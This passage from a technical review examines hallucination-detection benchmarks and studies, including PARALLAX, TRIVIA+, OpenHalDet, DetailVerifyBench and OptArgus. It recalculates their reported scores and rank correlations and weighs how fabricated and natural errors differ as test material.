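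| Dataset | Text baseline | DRIFT, main results | DRIFT, verification | DRIFT, transfer experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.910 | 0.640 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.890 | 0.401 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | – | 0.595 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.53 | – | 0.478 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.47 | – | 0.437 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.915 | 0.804 |

The last column gives results for training and testing on the same dataset. Measured from the 0.64 in that column, the fall to 0.62 on HaluEval would be only 0.02. The transfer experiment may have used a different set-up, since most of its scores are lower, but the paper does not say so. The direction of the HaluEval result is plausible, given what others have found about the dataset's answers, but the size of the fall is uncertain and may be much less than 0.34.

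### The text baseline and the paired answers

Hussain and Kantarcioglu use a text baseline called TxtEmb to estimate how much of a detector's score comes from wording. The baseline represents each answer by its words, gives more weight to rare words, and measures how similar the hallucinated answer is to the reference answer. If a detector's AUROC is within 0.05 of the baseline's, they treat it as a likely artifact.

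The baseline requires the reference answer, which a deployed detector does not have. A false answer nearly always differs in wording from the correct one, so detecting that difference is weak evidence of an artifact. The baseline can distinguish "U.S. Highway 70" from "U.S. Highway 60", even though nothing in "U.S. Highway 70" reveals its label to someone who has not seen the right answer. A length rule uses only the answer, so its 93.3% is much stronger evidence.

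It is also unclear how the baseline scores correct answers, because its formula gives only one similarity for each pair. If it compared each correct answer with the reference, which is the same text, the similarity would be 1 and the AUROC would be close to 1 on any paired dataset, but the AUROC on TruthfulQA is 0.69. On the legal set, the baseline scores 0.89 and DRIFT only 0.53, so a high baseline score does not mean that a probe will find the clue.

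Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that the four teacher-forced datasets put the correct and the hallucinated answer in the same prompt. If their experiments used such prompts, the problem comes partly from how they formatted the data. HaluEval supplies both answers, but its own detection task presents one at a time, and Chundru and Biswas also gave their detector a single response. The length clue remains whether the prompt contains one answer or both.

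Pairing also changes what a near-chance score means. Some methods measure only how much fresh samples differ and do not use the answer under test. If a dataset has a correct and a false answer to each question, such a method gives both answers the same score. The scores then have the same distribution in both classes, so the expected AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well the method measures a model's uncertainty.

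INSIDE, which measures the spread of activations across samples, scored 0.50 on both HaluEval and MedHallu, as this argument predicts, but 0.59 on TruthfulQA, which the argument does not explain. The test could not have shown that methods of this type work, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu take a method's near-chance score on these sets as a sign that it fails to detect hallucinations.

A related problem could produce scores below chance. One of the paper's own methods, a classifier trained on the variance of activations across ten samples, scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu suggest that the signal is reversed because models repeat popular myths confidently. But a trained classifier would normally learn a reversed signal from its training data. The way the data were split could also explain the score. If the correct answer to a question is in the training set and the false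 one is in the test set, the two have nearly the same features but opposite labels, so a classifier that memorises the first will get the second wrong. Keeping both answers to a question in the same set would avoid this.

### RAGTruth in PARALLAX

On RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and that none was significantly better than chance, but their own table gives 0.78 for the method based on activation variance and 0.39 for another method, PRISM. If the 0.78 is right, one of the paper's main conclusions is wrong, because at least one method based on activations works on RAGTruth. If it is a misprint, the other entries need checking too.

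The sample is also small. The paper uses 500 RAGTruth responses, 153 of them hallucinated, and reserves a fifth for testing. With about 31 hallucinated responses among the 100 tested, an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly 0.12. A weak but useful detector could easily score 0.55. The paper reports much narrower intervals, such as 0.889 to 0.938 for DRIFT on HaluBench. That is about the width expected from all 500 items, not 100, and the paper does not explain the difference.

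RAGTruth does not quite belong in the live-generated group either. Its human labels apply to responses that older models wrote, so Llama-3.3-70B must have read those responses instead of writing its own, as with HaluEval. The main difference from HaluEval is that in RAGTruth the same models wrote both the correct and the hallucinated responses.

DRIFT's probe scored 0.47 on RAGTruth, so foreign text alone did not give it a high score. This suggests that the probe needs some difference between the two classes, such as length or style, to score well. The low score could also mean that RAGTruth's errors are hard for the probe to detect for unrelated reasons. A clearer test would compare the inspected model's own errors with another model's errors on the same questions, matched for length and difficulty.

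### What the HaluBench score means

The most encouraging result in *PARALLAX* is on HaluBench, a question-answering benchmark released with a hallucination detector called Lynx. DRIFT and an older probe, SAPLMA, both scored 0.91 on HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged about 0.88 across the twelve models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu regard HaluBench as freely generated, so they treat these scores as evidence that probes can detect a model's real mistakes.

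Several of the paper's results cast doubt on that description. The text baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results, but about 0.50 on live-generated data according to a diagram. A baseline that compares wording should find little difference between the two classes if the same model wrote both under the same conditions. The paper also states that two of its methods require teacher-forced data, yet one of them scored 0.97 on HaluBench.

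The transfer results are the most informative. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluEval and tested it on HaluBench, it scored 0.725, higher than the 0.640 it reached on HaluEval itself in that experiment. They call this good transfer within the same group, although they had placed the two datasets in different groups. When trained on RAGTruth, which they had grouped with HaluBench, DRIFT scored 0.307 on HaluBench, well below chance. In this comparison, HaluBench resembles HaluEval more than it resembles RAGTruth.

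*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) describes HaluBench as about 15,000 real-world prompts and responses with human labels, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu say the labels came from an automatic judge. Only 9,616 of the answers have three or more tokens, so more than a third have just one or two. Answers this short are typical of reference answers in older question collections and unusual for a chatbot answering freely.

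If HaluBench's false answers were made by altering correct ones, the 0.91 would be a score on fabricated errors, open to the same objections as the 0.96 on HaluEval. However the false answers were made, the inspected models would be reading answers they had not written, because the labels belong to a fixed set of answers. The score could still reflect a real ability to detect when an answer conflicts with a passage, but it would not show that a probe can detect when the model it inspects is about to make a mistake.

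## Studies that run the same detectors on several benchmarks

Researchers can test whether the way a benchmark was built matters by running the same detectors on benchmarks with induced and natural hallucinations, then comparing the detectors' scores and rankings. This is difficult because two benchmarks usually also differ in their questions, passages, answering models and labels. In one of the clearest comparisons of this kind, Chen and colleagues tested six detectors on the question-answering parts of HaluEval and RAGTruth, on a small set called Dolly, and on their own benchmark, TRIVIA+. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on request, while the errors in the other three sets are models' own mistakes.

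### The making of TRIVIA+

TRIVIA+ takes its questions and passages from five older collections, which cover trivia, web searches, Wikipedia, medical papers on COVID-19, and paragraphs that require counting or arithmetic. Chen and colleagues first had a large commercial model, which they could not name for legal reasons, answer the questions. They used ROUGE to measure each answer's word overlap with the reference answer, and kept the questions whose answers scored below 0.1. Two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, then answered the same questions.

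The filter was meant to find more hallucinations for the same annotation effort. It probably also kept many correct answers that were simply longer than the reference. Only 18.4% of the commercial model's answers were hallucinated, compared with 41.2% of Gemma's and 42.6% of Mixtral's. Chen and colleagues checked whether the filter had favoured errors that are easy to detect, and found that AUROC differed by at most about 0.05 between answers with almost no overlap and those with slightly more. But both groups fall below the cut-off of 0.1, so the check does not show how the selected answers differ from the ones left out.

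Eighteen annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. An answer counted as hallucinated if at least one sentence was contradicted or not mentioned. In an example about the Battle of Gettysburg, two sentences are supported, but the answer counts as hallucinated because it gives a casualty figure that is not in the passage.

Annotation was hard, partly because the passages average 9,300 characters and the longest has 94,000. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, so each item received between two and six votes. Chen and colleagues report inter-annotator agreement of 0.46 (Fleiss's kappa), lower than AuthenHallu's 0.591. The finished benchmark has 3,224 answers, of which 1,123 (35%) are hallucinated. About 60% of the hallucinations come from the paragraphs that require counting or arithmetic.

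### Six detectors on four benchmarks

The six detectors belong to three families. Two are versions of SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with three fresh samples. One version took its samples from GPT-4-mini and the other from Claude Sonnet 3.5, regardless of which model wrote the answer being tested. Three detectors use Claude Sonnet 3.5 as a judge: one with a plain prompt, one with three examples of earlier mistakes added, and one with a prompt rewritten by an automatic tool. The sixth is Mistral 7B, fine-tuned separately on the training data of each benchmark except Dolly, which was too small.

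Each cell gives F1 and then AUROC. The last row is for a detector that flags every answer.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.996 / 0.999 | 0.671 / 0.871 | – | 0.663 / 0.777 |
| Consistency, GPT-4-mini | 0.870 / 0.908 | 0.342 / 0.584 | 0.664 / 0.708 | 0.614 / 0.729 |
| Consistency, Claude | 0.869 / 0.906 | 0.346 / 0.586 | 0.667 / 0.733 | 0.675 / 0.795 |
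| Judge, plain prompt | 0.825 / 0.815 | 0.617 / 0.825 | 0.651 / 0.692 | 0.694 / 0.766 |
| Judge, with examples | 0.828 / 0.814 | 0.628 / 0.836 | 0.646 / 0.660 | 0.692 / 0.764 |
| Judge, rewritten prompt | 0.843 / 0.832 | 0.538 / 0.800 | 0.645 / 0.646 | 0.670 / 0.743 |
| Flag everything | 0.67 / 0.5 | 0.30 / 0.5 | 0.60 / 0.5 | 0.52 / 0.5 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that every detector's F1 drops from above 0.8 on HaluEval to below 0.7 on all the other sets. They take this as evidence that fabricated hallucinations are easier to detect. This is consistent with their embedding maps, in which HaluEval's two classes are separated.

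The fine-tuned detector's performance drops sharply by either measure, with its AUROC falling from 0.999 on HaluEval to 0.871 on RAGTruth and 0.777 on TRIVIA+. The plain judge's AUROC is slightly higher on RAGTruth than on HaluEval and only 0.049 lower on TRIVIA+. One would expect this pattern if HaluEval's answer lengths help a trained detector but not a judge.

### How much of the drop is due to prevalence

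The plain judge's F1 falls from 0.825 on HaluEval to 0.617 on RAGTruth even though its AUROC does not fall. The difference is mostly due to prevalence. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, but far fewer of RAGTruth's test answers are. The exact share can be worked out from the published precision P, recall R and accuracy A, because a detector's mistakes are either missed hallucinations or false alarms:

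1 − A = p[(1 − R) + R(1/P − 1)],

where p is the prevalence. For the plain judge on RAGTruth, P is 0.482, R is 0.856 and A is 0.806, which gives a prevalence of 0.18. The other detectors' figures give almost the same answer. This is lower than the 29.1% for RAGTruth's question-answering part as a whole.

On HaluEval, the plain judge flags 87% of hallucinated answers and 24% of correct ones. If 18% of the answers were hallucinated, the same rates would give an F1 of 0.59, slightly below the judge's 0.617 on RAGTruth. So the judge's lower F1 on RAGTruth than on HaluEval isn't evidence that natural errors are harder for it to detect.

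Prevalence also explains why the consistency detectors had F1 scores of only 0.34 and 0.35 on RAGTruth, where flagging every answer would score about 0.30. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised F1, and when a detector is weak and hallucinations are rare, that threshold flags nearly every answer. The version with GPT-4-mini flagged 94% of the hallucinated answers, but also about 77% of the correct ones.

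The consistency detectors' AUROC also drops, from about 0.91 on HaluEval to 0.58 or 0.59 on RAGTruth, so prevalence alone doesn't explain their worse results. A likely reason is that RAGTruth's answers are longer. If a HaluEval answer names one highway and the three samples name another, the conflict is obvious. With a long answer about pregnancy scans, the samples may mention different details even if every sentence is correct, which would cause false alarms. The same would happen with fabricated answers of that length.

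### Whether the detectors keep their order

The table below ranks the detectors on the three benchmarks where all six have scores, with 1 as the best.

| Detector | HaluEval F1 | RAGTruth F1 | TRIVIA+ F1 | HaluEval AUROC | RAGTruth AUROC | TRIVIA+ AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Consistency, GPT-4-mini | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Consistency, Claude | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
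| Judge, plain prompt | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge, with examples | 5 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge, rewritten prompt | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With n detectors and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a detector's two ranks. For F1 on HaluEval and TRIVIA+, the differences from top to bottom are 4, 4, 0, 5, 3 and 0. Their squares add up to 66, so ρ = 1 − 396/210 = −0.89. These are the correlations for all three pairs, calculated from the published scores:

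| Pair of benchmarks | ρ by F1 | ρ by AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval and TRIVIA+ | −0.89 | 0.14 |
| HaluEval and RAGTruth | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The correlation between the two benchmarks depends on the metric used to score the detectors. The −0.89 suggests that the fabricated benchmark nearly reverses the order of detectors, while the 0.14 by AUROC suggests that the orders are almost unrelated. Even the two natural sets agree only weakly with each other.

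Small differences in score change these figures a lot. On TRIVIA+, the top five F1 scores lie between 0.663 and 0.694. If the fine-tuned detector had scored 0.032 higher, it would have ranked first instead of fifth, and the correlation with HaluEval would have been −0.09 instead of −0.89. About 225 of the 645 answers in the test set are hallucinated, so a recall of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Differences between detectors are somewhat more certain than that, because all the detectors scored the same answers, but the order of the top five is still doubtful.

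Chen and colleagues also showed that wrong labels can easily change the detectors' ranking. They flipped 15% of the TRIVIA+ test labels at random and rescored every detector except the GPT-4-mini consistency detector. All five F1 scores were between 0.605 and 0.625, and the fine-tuned detector moved from last place to first.

Six detectors are also few for a rank correlation. Of the 720 possible orders, 24 would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.89, or one in 30. Chance could produce such a result more easily than that, because the table has six correlations to choose from and the detectors are not independent. Three are the same judge with different prompts, so anything that favours Claude's judgements on one benchmark will tend to help all three.

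### Why F1 and AUROC give different orders

The judges output only yes or no, whereas the other three detectors give graded scores. This puts the judges at a disadvantage in AUROC, because all the answers a judge flags are tied. A graded score can break those ties, often correctly.

For a yes-or-no detector, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so all six detectors can be compared by calculating balanced accuracy for the graded ones at the thresholds Chen and colleagues used. On TRIVIA+, switching from AUROC to balanced accuracy lowers the score of the consistency detector with Claude from 0.795 to 0.750 and that of the fine-tuned detector from 0.777 to 0.738, both below the plain judge's 0.766. The six detectors then rank in the same order as they do by F1, and the correlation with HaluEval is −0.83. The change in correlation from −0.89 to 0.14 therefore comes mainly from AUROC giving credit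 for graded scores, which the judges didn't supply.

F1 isn't necessarily a better measure than AUROC, because it also favours the graded detectors a little, though in a different way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the F1 thresholds on the test data, which may make the scores too high. Only the graded detectors could benefit, because the judges have no threshold to adjust. A fairer test would have the judges give a confidence score and would choose every threshold on separate data.

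### Dolly and the disagreement between natural sets

Dolly has only 100 samples, with answers from seven models, but it is a useful check because its questions come from the same collection of web searches as RAGTruth's question-answering part. Both sets contain naturally occurring errors. If how a benchmark was built determined how detectors rank on it, the rankings on these two sets should be fairly similar.

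By AUROC, both consistency detectors beat all three judges on Dolly, as they do on HaluEval. On RAGTruth, all three judges beat both consistency detectors by more than 0.2. Leaving out the fine-tuned detector, which Chen and colleagues did not test on Dolly, the correlations by AUROC for the other five are:

| | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | −1.00 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| RAGTruth | | −0.60 | 0.30 |
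| Dolly | | | 0.40 |

The highest correlation is between HaluEval, a fabricated set, and Dolly, a natural one. The three pairs of natural sets average 0.03, and the three pairs that include HaluEval average −0.23. This is slight evidence that natural sets correlate better with each other than with HaluEval, but the correlations within each group vary far more than the two averages differ.

The judges' yes-or-no format may partly explain the result on Dolly. In balanced accuracy, the plain judge scores higher there (0.692) than the consistency detector with Claude (0.672). On HaluEval, the consistency detectors stay ahead of the judges by either measure. Dolly has too few items to show whether consistency detectors do better than judges on its errors, but the results do show that how detectors rank on one natural set is a poor guide to how they rank on another.

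### Differences that have nothing to do with fabrication

Belikova and Rykov consider scores from two benchmarks directly comparable only if the benchmarks have compatible items, labels, units of text and scoring. How the builders obtained the errors affects only some of these properties. HaluEval and TRIVIA+ also differ in passage length, the models that wrote the answers, the amount of training data and labelling method.

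Chen and colleagues' results can be separated by passage length. HaluEval's passages average 344 characters, and none is longer than 1,557. On TRIVIA+ items with passages under 1,000 characters, the consistency detector with Claude had the highest F1, 0.739, and the fine-tuned detector came second with 0.725. On passages over 5,000 characters, the plain judge had the highest F1, 0.621, and the fine-tuned detector had the lowest, 0.504. The correlation between the detectors' rankings on the two groups is −0.09, even though both groups come from the same benchmark and were constructed the same way.

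Comparing HaluEval with only the short-passage items raises the correlation by F1 from −0.89 to 0.09. The short-passage scores are also close together and come from fewer items, so the new figure is no more reliable than the old one. Still, anyone who compares benchmarks without accounting for passage length could easily mistake its effect for an effect of fabrication.

Chen and colleagues conclude that all the detectors get much worse on long passages, but prevalence changes here too, from 40.0% hallucinated answers with short passages to 27.8% with long ones. If the plain judge flagged the same shares of hallucinated and correct answers at every length, its F1 would still drop by about 0.09, almost exactly the observed drop. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell by 0.22, much more than prevalence can explain. Its training may be partly responsible, because Chen and colleagues left out the longest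 16% of the TRIVIA+ training items.

Chen and colleagues also trained a new version of the fine-tuned detector for each benchmark, and HaluEval has far more training items than TRIVIA+. Some of the detector's advantage on HaluEval could therefore come from extra training data. Training on equally large samples from each benchmark would separate the effect of training-set size from other differences between the benchmarks.

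The source of the labels can also favour one family of detectors. When Chen and colleagues replaced the human test labels on TRIVIA+ with the plain judge's own verdicts, the F1 of the judge with examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929, while the fine-tuned detector's rose only from 0.663 to 0.708. The answers and detectors were the same in both cases. A benchmark with human labels and one with labels from a language model could therefore rank the same detectors differently, even if the errors in both were equally natural.

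Scoring rules matter most when detectors mark individual words. Belikova and Rykov scored Mu-SHROOM's annotators against each other using two references for the same errors and spans. The first included only characters that a majority had marked, and the second included every character that at least one of the other annotators had marked. Switching from the first to the second lowered the average F1 from 0.288 to 0.071 under a rule that requires identical spans, but raised it from 0.410 to 0.750 under a rule that accepts any span lying inside a marked region.

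A detector can also score quite differently on two benchmarks that both contain models' own errors. Chen and colleagues tested ReDeEP, a detector that uses the attention patterns and internal predictions of a Llama 2 model. With the 7-billion-parameter version, its AUROC was 0.737 on RAGTruth and 0.593 on TRIVIA+. Part of the gap arises because 14% of the TRIVIA+ answers came with passages too long for the available memory and received a default score of 0.5. The RAGTruth figure also covers all three of that benchmark's tasks, so a detector can gain from differences between the tasks.

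ReDeEP also did better when the inspected model had written the answers itself. With the 13-billion-parameter version of that model, AUROC was 0.798 on its own RAGTruth answers and 0.727 on answers from all six models. With the smaller version, the difference was only 0.010. The errors occurred naturally in both cases, so any benefit came from testing the model on its own errors or from the narrower mix of answers.

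### Standardising how models answer and how answers are labelled

OpenHalDet removes several of these differences. Li and colleagues had each model answer the questions from all 17 datasets itself, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. All the detectors then assessed the same answers with the same labels. OpenHalDet takes only questions and passages from HaluEval, so no detector assessed ChatGPT's fabricated answers. If fabrication were the main reason that detectors rank differently across benchmarks, their ranking should be much the same on HaluEval's questions as on RAGTruth's prompts.

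The table shows AUROC for some of the detectors on two of the models. PRISM, SAPLMA and MIND are probes. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and self-evaluation prompts the model to assess whether its answer is correct.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, HaluEval questions | Llama-3.1-8B, RAGTruth prompts | Qwen3-8B, HaluEval questions | Qwen3-8B, RAGTruth prompts |
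|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.579 | 0.603 |
| MIND | 0.860 | 0.652 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| SAPLMA | 0.856 | 0.780 | 0.779 | 0.734 |
| Perplexity | 0.825 | 0.708 | 0.747 | 0.690 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.538 | 0.679 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.755 | 0.567 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.684 | 0.513 | 0.613 | 0.612 |

The published tables have 17 rows of scores because SelfCheckGPT appears in two versions. The row for HaloScope, a detector that reads internal activations, has identical scores for two Llama models on many datasets, which looks like a copying error. Without that row, the correlation between the detectors' rankings on HaluEval's questions and on RAGTruth's prompts is 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.22, 0.30 and 0.38 for the other three models tested on all the datasets. The ranking therefore changes considerably between datasets even without any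 fabricated answers.

Changing the model has a similar effect. On HaluEval's questions, the detector rankings for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B have a correlation of 0.40. PRISM ranks first of 16 detectors on Llama and fourteenth on Qwen. Two benchmarks that obtain errors in the same way could therefore produce rankings that differ this much because they collect answers from different models.

Some differences between detectors are too large to be sampling error. On Llama-3.2-3B's answers to HaluEval's questions, the 95% interval for AUROC is 0.840 to 0.890 for MIND and 0.771 to 0.820 for perplexity. Other comparisons are much less certain, and one code-writing dataset's test set has only 33 answers.

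In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues used the test data to decide whether a high score from a detector indicates hallucination or correctness. This can hide failures, because a detector that ranked answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.40, could be reported as 0.60. None of the published scores is below 0.5. This practice inflates the scores of weak detectors most and may change the order of the lower half of the ranking.

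In PARALLAX, the probe DRIFT scored only 0.62 when Llama-3.3-70B wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions. Probes did better in OpenHalDet on the same model's answers to these questions, with AUROCs of 0.835 for PRISM, 0.801 for SAPLMA and 0.789 for MIND. The two studies used different probes and labels, and answer length could still be helping the probes in OpenHalDet. But these scores suggest that DRIFT's 0.62 is not a general limit on how well probes can detect natural errors.

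### An audit of two small models

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, also kept the questions and procedure fixed while changing the model. They tested two models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, compressed to four bits per weight. They asked each model 200 TriviaQA questions without supporting passages and scored the answers with four detectors. One detector used the model's confidence in the words it generated, and the other three compared the answer with five samples or the samples with each other.

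| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between answer and samples | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Model's confidence in its words | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |

Semantic entropy ranked last on the Llama model and first on the Qwen model. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.80, which Mittal and Mittal describe as an inversion. They conclude that developers should retest detectors on the model they plan to use.

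The advice is sensible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. With only four detectors, a third of all possible rankings would give a correlation at least as strong as −0.80 in either direction. The scores on the Qwen model are all within 0.036 of each other, and the confidence intervals overlap on both models. According to the labels, Llama answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly and Qwen only 5, so each correct Qwen answer accounts for a fifth of the AUROC. These accuracies seem very low for models of this size. The labelling rule was based on word matching and may have rejected correct answers given as full sentences.

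Mittal and Mittal ran the same detectors on TruthfulQA's questions and got AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59. They blame the labels, which came from comparing the words of each answer with TruthfulQA's lists of true and false answers. That method marked about 60% of the answers correct, but they would expect less than 30% from models this small. Many of the labels were probably wrong, which would pull the scores towards chance.

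OpenHalDet suggests that labels are only part of the explanation. It used GPT-4o-mini instead of a word-matching rule to label answers, but on Llama-3.2-3B's answers, semantic entropy still scored only 0.544 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.791 on TriviaQA. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.663 on TruthfulQA and 0.845 on TriviaQA. Both gaps are larger than the TruthfulQA scores' margin of error, which is about 0.09 with 154 answers in the test set.

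A likely reason is that the model repeated some of TruthfulQA's misconceptions in every sample. Two of the probes, SAPLMA and MIND, scored about 0.75 on the same answers. The models wrote all of these wrong answers themselves, but how well a detector found them depended heavily on why the model was wrong.

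## Studies that compare both kinds of error in the same material

A paired study runs the same detectors on natural and fabricated errors in the same material. In the Zilpo Road example, a researcher could have an annotator correct the reply that misplaced the junction, then change "60" to "70" in the corrected reply. The two incorrect replies would share the same question, passage and nearly all their wording. If the detectors' scores or ranking differed between them, the cause could not be topic, passage length or writing style, any of which could explain a disagreement between two separate benchmarks.

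Even in the same material, planted errors may differ in type from natural ones, and annotators may miss some natural errors. The two versions of a text can also contain different numbers of errors, which can change a detector's F1 even if it is equally good at recognising errors in both. Suppose a detector finds half of the wrong words in a 200-word text and also flags two correct words. Its F1 is 0.40 if the text has two wrong words and 0.57 if it has eight.

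### Natural and injected errors in image captions

The largest paired comparison is in *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for which Gemini 3 Pro described 1,000 images, 200 each of software screenshots, natural scenes, charts, film frames and posters. The captions average about 200 words. Annotators corrected false visual details without changing other wording, so comparing the two versions showed where each error was. They found errors in 1,724 places. About 63% of the captions had at least one error, ranging from 26% for natural scenes to 90% for posters.

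The team then planted new errors in the corrected captions. Gemini 3 Flash changed details such as a number, a colour or the position of an object. GPT-5.2 read the altered caption without the image and tried to find the changes. The team removed any error GPT-5.2 caught, since a reader could spot it from the text alone. They then told Gemini 3 Flash which errors had failed and why, and had it try again.

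Two rounds of filtering made the errors much harder to find, even for detectors that could see the image. GPT-5.2's F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.43, and its recall from 0.75 to 0.53. A third round changed almost nothing. The F1 of Qwen3-VL-8B fell almost as much, from 0.57 to 0.39, even though GPT-5.2 was the filter and Qwen3-VL-8B had no part in the filtering.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 detectors on both versions. Each was a model given the image and the caption and prompted to copy out the caption with tags around the wrong words. One was Qwen3-VL-8B again, with a decoding method meant to reduce hallucination. The table gives word-level F1 for the ten that scored above 0.03 on natural errors.

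| Detector | Natural errors | Fabricated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Seed2.0-pro | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

Most detectors did far worse on the natural errors, but part of the gap may come from the scoring. Seed2.0-pro's overall recall on natural errors is 0.12, but its recall on spatial relations, the most common category, is 0.16, and of the eight categories reported only shape is below 0.14. Pooling the errors is unlikely to give an overall figure that low. Averaging the scores over captions could, if a caption without errors counts as zero. In that case, dividing the natural scores by 0.63, the share of captions that contain errors, would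 correct them. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 would then rise from 0.10 to 0.16, which is still only a quarter of its score on fabricated errors.

Gemini 3 Pro's recall is lower on natural errors than on induced ones in every category reported for both: 0.09 against 0.63 for spatial relations, 0.10 against 0.72 for colours, and 0.40 against 0.88 for text in the image. The mix of error types therefore does not explain the gap either. A difference in error density is also not enough to explain the gap, because recall does not depend directly on how many errors a caption contains.

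A more likely explanation is that the two procedures put errors in different places. A natural error occurs at a detail that Gemini 3 Pro misread, and other models may well misread it too. In one screenshot, the caption listed a Safari icon that was not there. The icon normally appears in the row of applications at the bottom of a Mac screen, and most detectors missed the error. An injected error usually replaces a detail that Gemini 3 Pro had described correctly, so the detail is probably easy to see. If this is right, injected errors could be too easy to detect even when their wording and type are entirely realistic.

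### Whether the order of the caption detectors holds

Although the scores differ greatly between the two versions, Wang and colleagues found that the detectors ranked in much the same order. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.86 for F1, 0.84 for precision and 0.95 for recall. They conclude that fabricated errors can be used in place of natural ones to compare models.

Five of the 15 detectors had an F1 of 0.03 or less on natural errors, and including detectors that nearly always fail can raise a correlation. Some of them may have failed at copying the caption with tags, which would lower their scores on both versions whatever their ability to find errors. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores, which are rounded to two decimals, shows how much depends on the weak detectors:

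| Detectors included | ρ by F1 | ρ by precision | ρ by recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| The ten with a natural F1 above 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| The seven with the highest natural F1 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.92 |

Removing the five weakest detectors lowers the F1 correlation only moderately, but little correlation remains among the seven best. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-9B tie for last of the seven on natural errors but beat Seed2.0-pro and Qwen3.5-35B on fabricated ones. Correlations usually fall when detectors are closer in ability, and seven detectors are too few for a precise estimate. Their scores on natural errors also lie between 0.08 and 0.13, so small measurement errors could change their order. The fabricated version seems good enough to separate weak detectors from capable ones, but not to choose among the best.

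The ranking by recall holds even among the seven models. This could mean that the same models are best at finding both kinds of error. But recall also rises when a model flags more words, rightly or wrongly, and a model that flags many words in one version will probably do so in the other. The correlation by precision is much lower, which gives some support to the second explanation.

The models' roles in building the benchmark could also affect how they rank as detectors. Gemini 3 Pro was tested on its own mistakes, and a smaller Gemini model planted the fabricated ones. The two Gemini detectors rank first and second on fabricated errors, but second and joint fourth on natural ones. Models may have trouble detecting their own mistakes, or may more easily detect changes made by a related model, but the differences are too small to establish either. GPT-5.2 ranks ninth on fabricated errors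 and tenth on natural ones, so its use as a filter did not visibly hurt its rank.

### Errors in optimisation models

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) paired the two kinds of error in a more technical task. A language model receives a planning problem in words, such as how to schedule deliveries at the lowest cost, and writes a mathematical model and the code to solve it. A hallucination here is a mismatch between the problem, the mathematics and the code. For example, the problem may require exactly two of something while the mathematics allows at most two. Code with such a mismatch can still produce the right answer. For some of the language models tested, up to 31.1% of the outputs with the correct final value contained a hallucination.

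The study starts from 484 problems with expert-checked solutions, which form the clean part of the benchmark. For the injected part, the team inserted errors into these solutions one at a time, producing 1,266 items. For the natural part, 13 language models each attempted all 484 problems, and experts labelled the 6,292 results.

Li and colleagues compared two detectors, both using DeepSeek-V3.2. The baseline checks everything in a single call. OptArgus sends each item to specialists in objectives, variables, constraints and code, then merges and ranks their findings. OptArgus came out ahead on every part:

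| Part | Measure | Single call | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct items with no error reported | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Injected | First finding names the right broad category | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Injected | First finding names the exact error type | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Natural | F1 for whether an item is hallucinated | 0.521 | 0.617 |
| Natural | F1 for broad categories, averaged equally | 0.382 | 0.512 |

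OptArgus also stayed ahead when both detectors used Qwen3-Max-Preview instead, though only slightly in naming the exact type of injected error.

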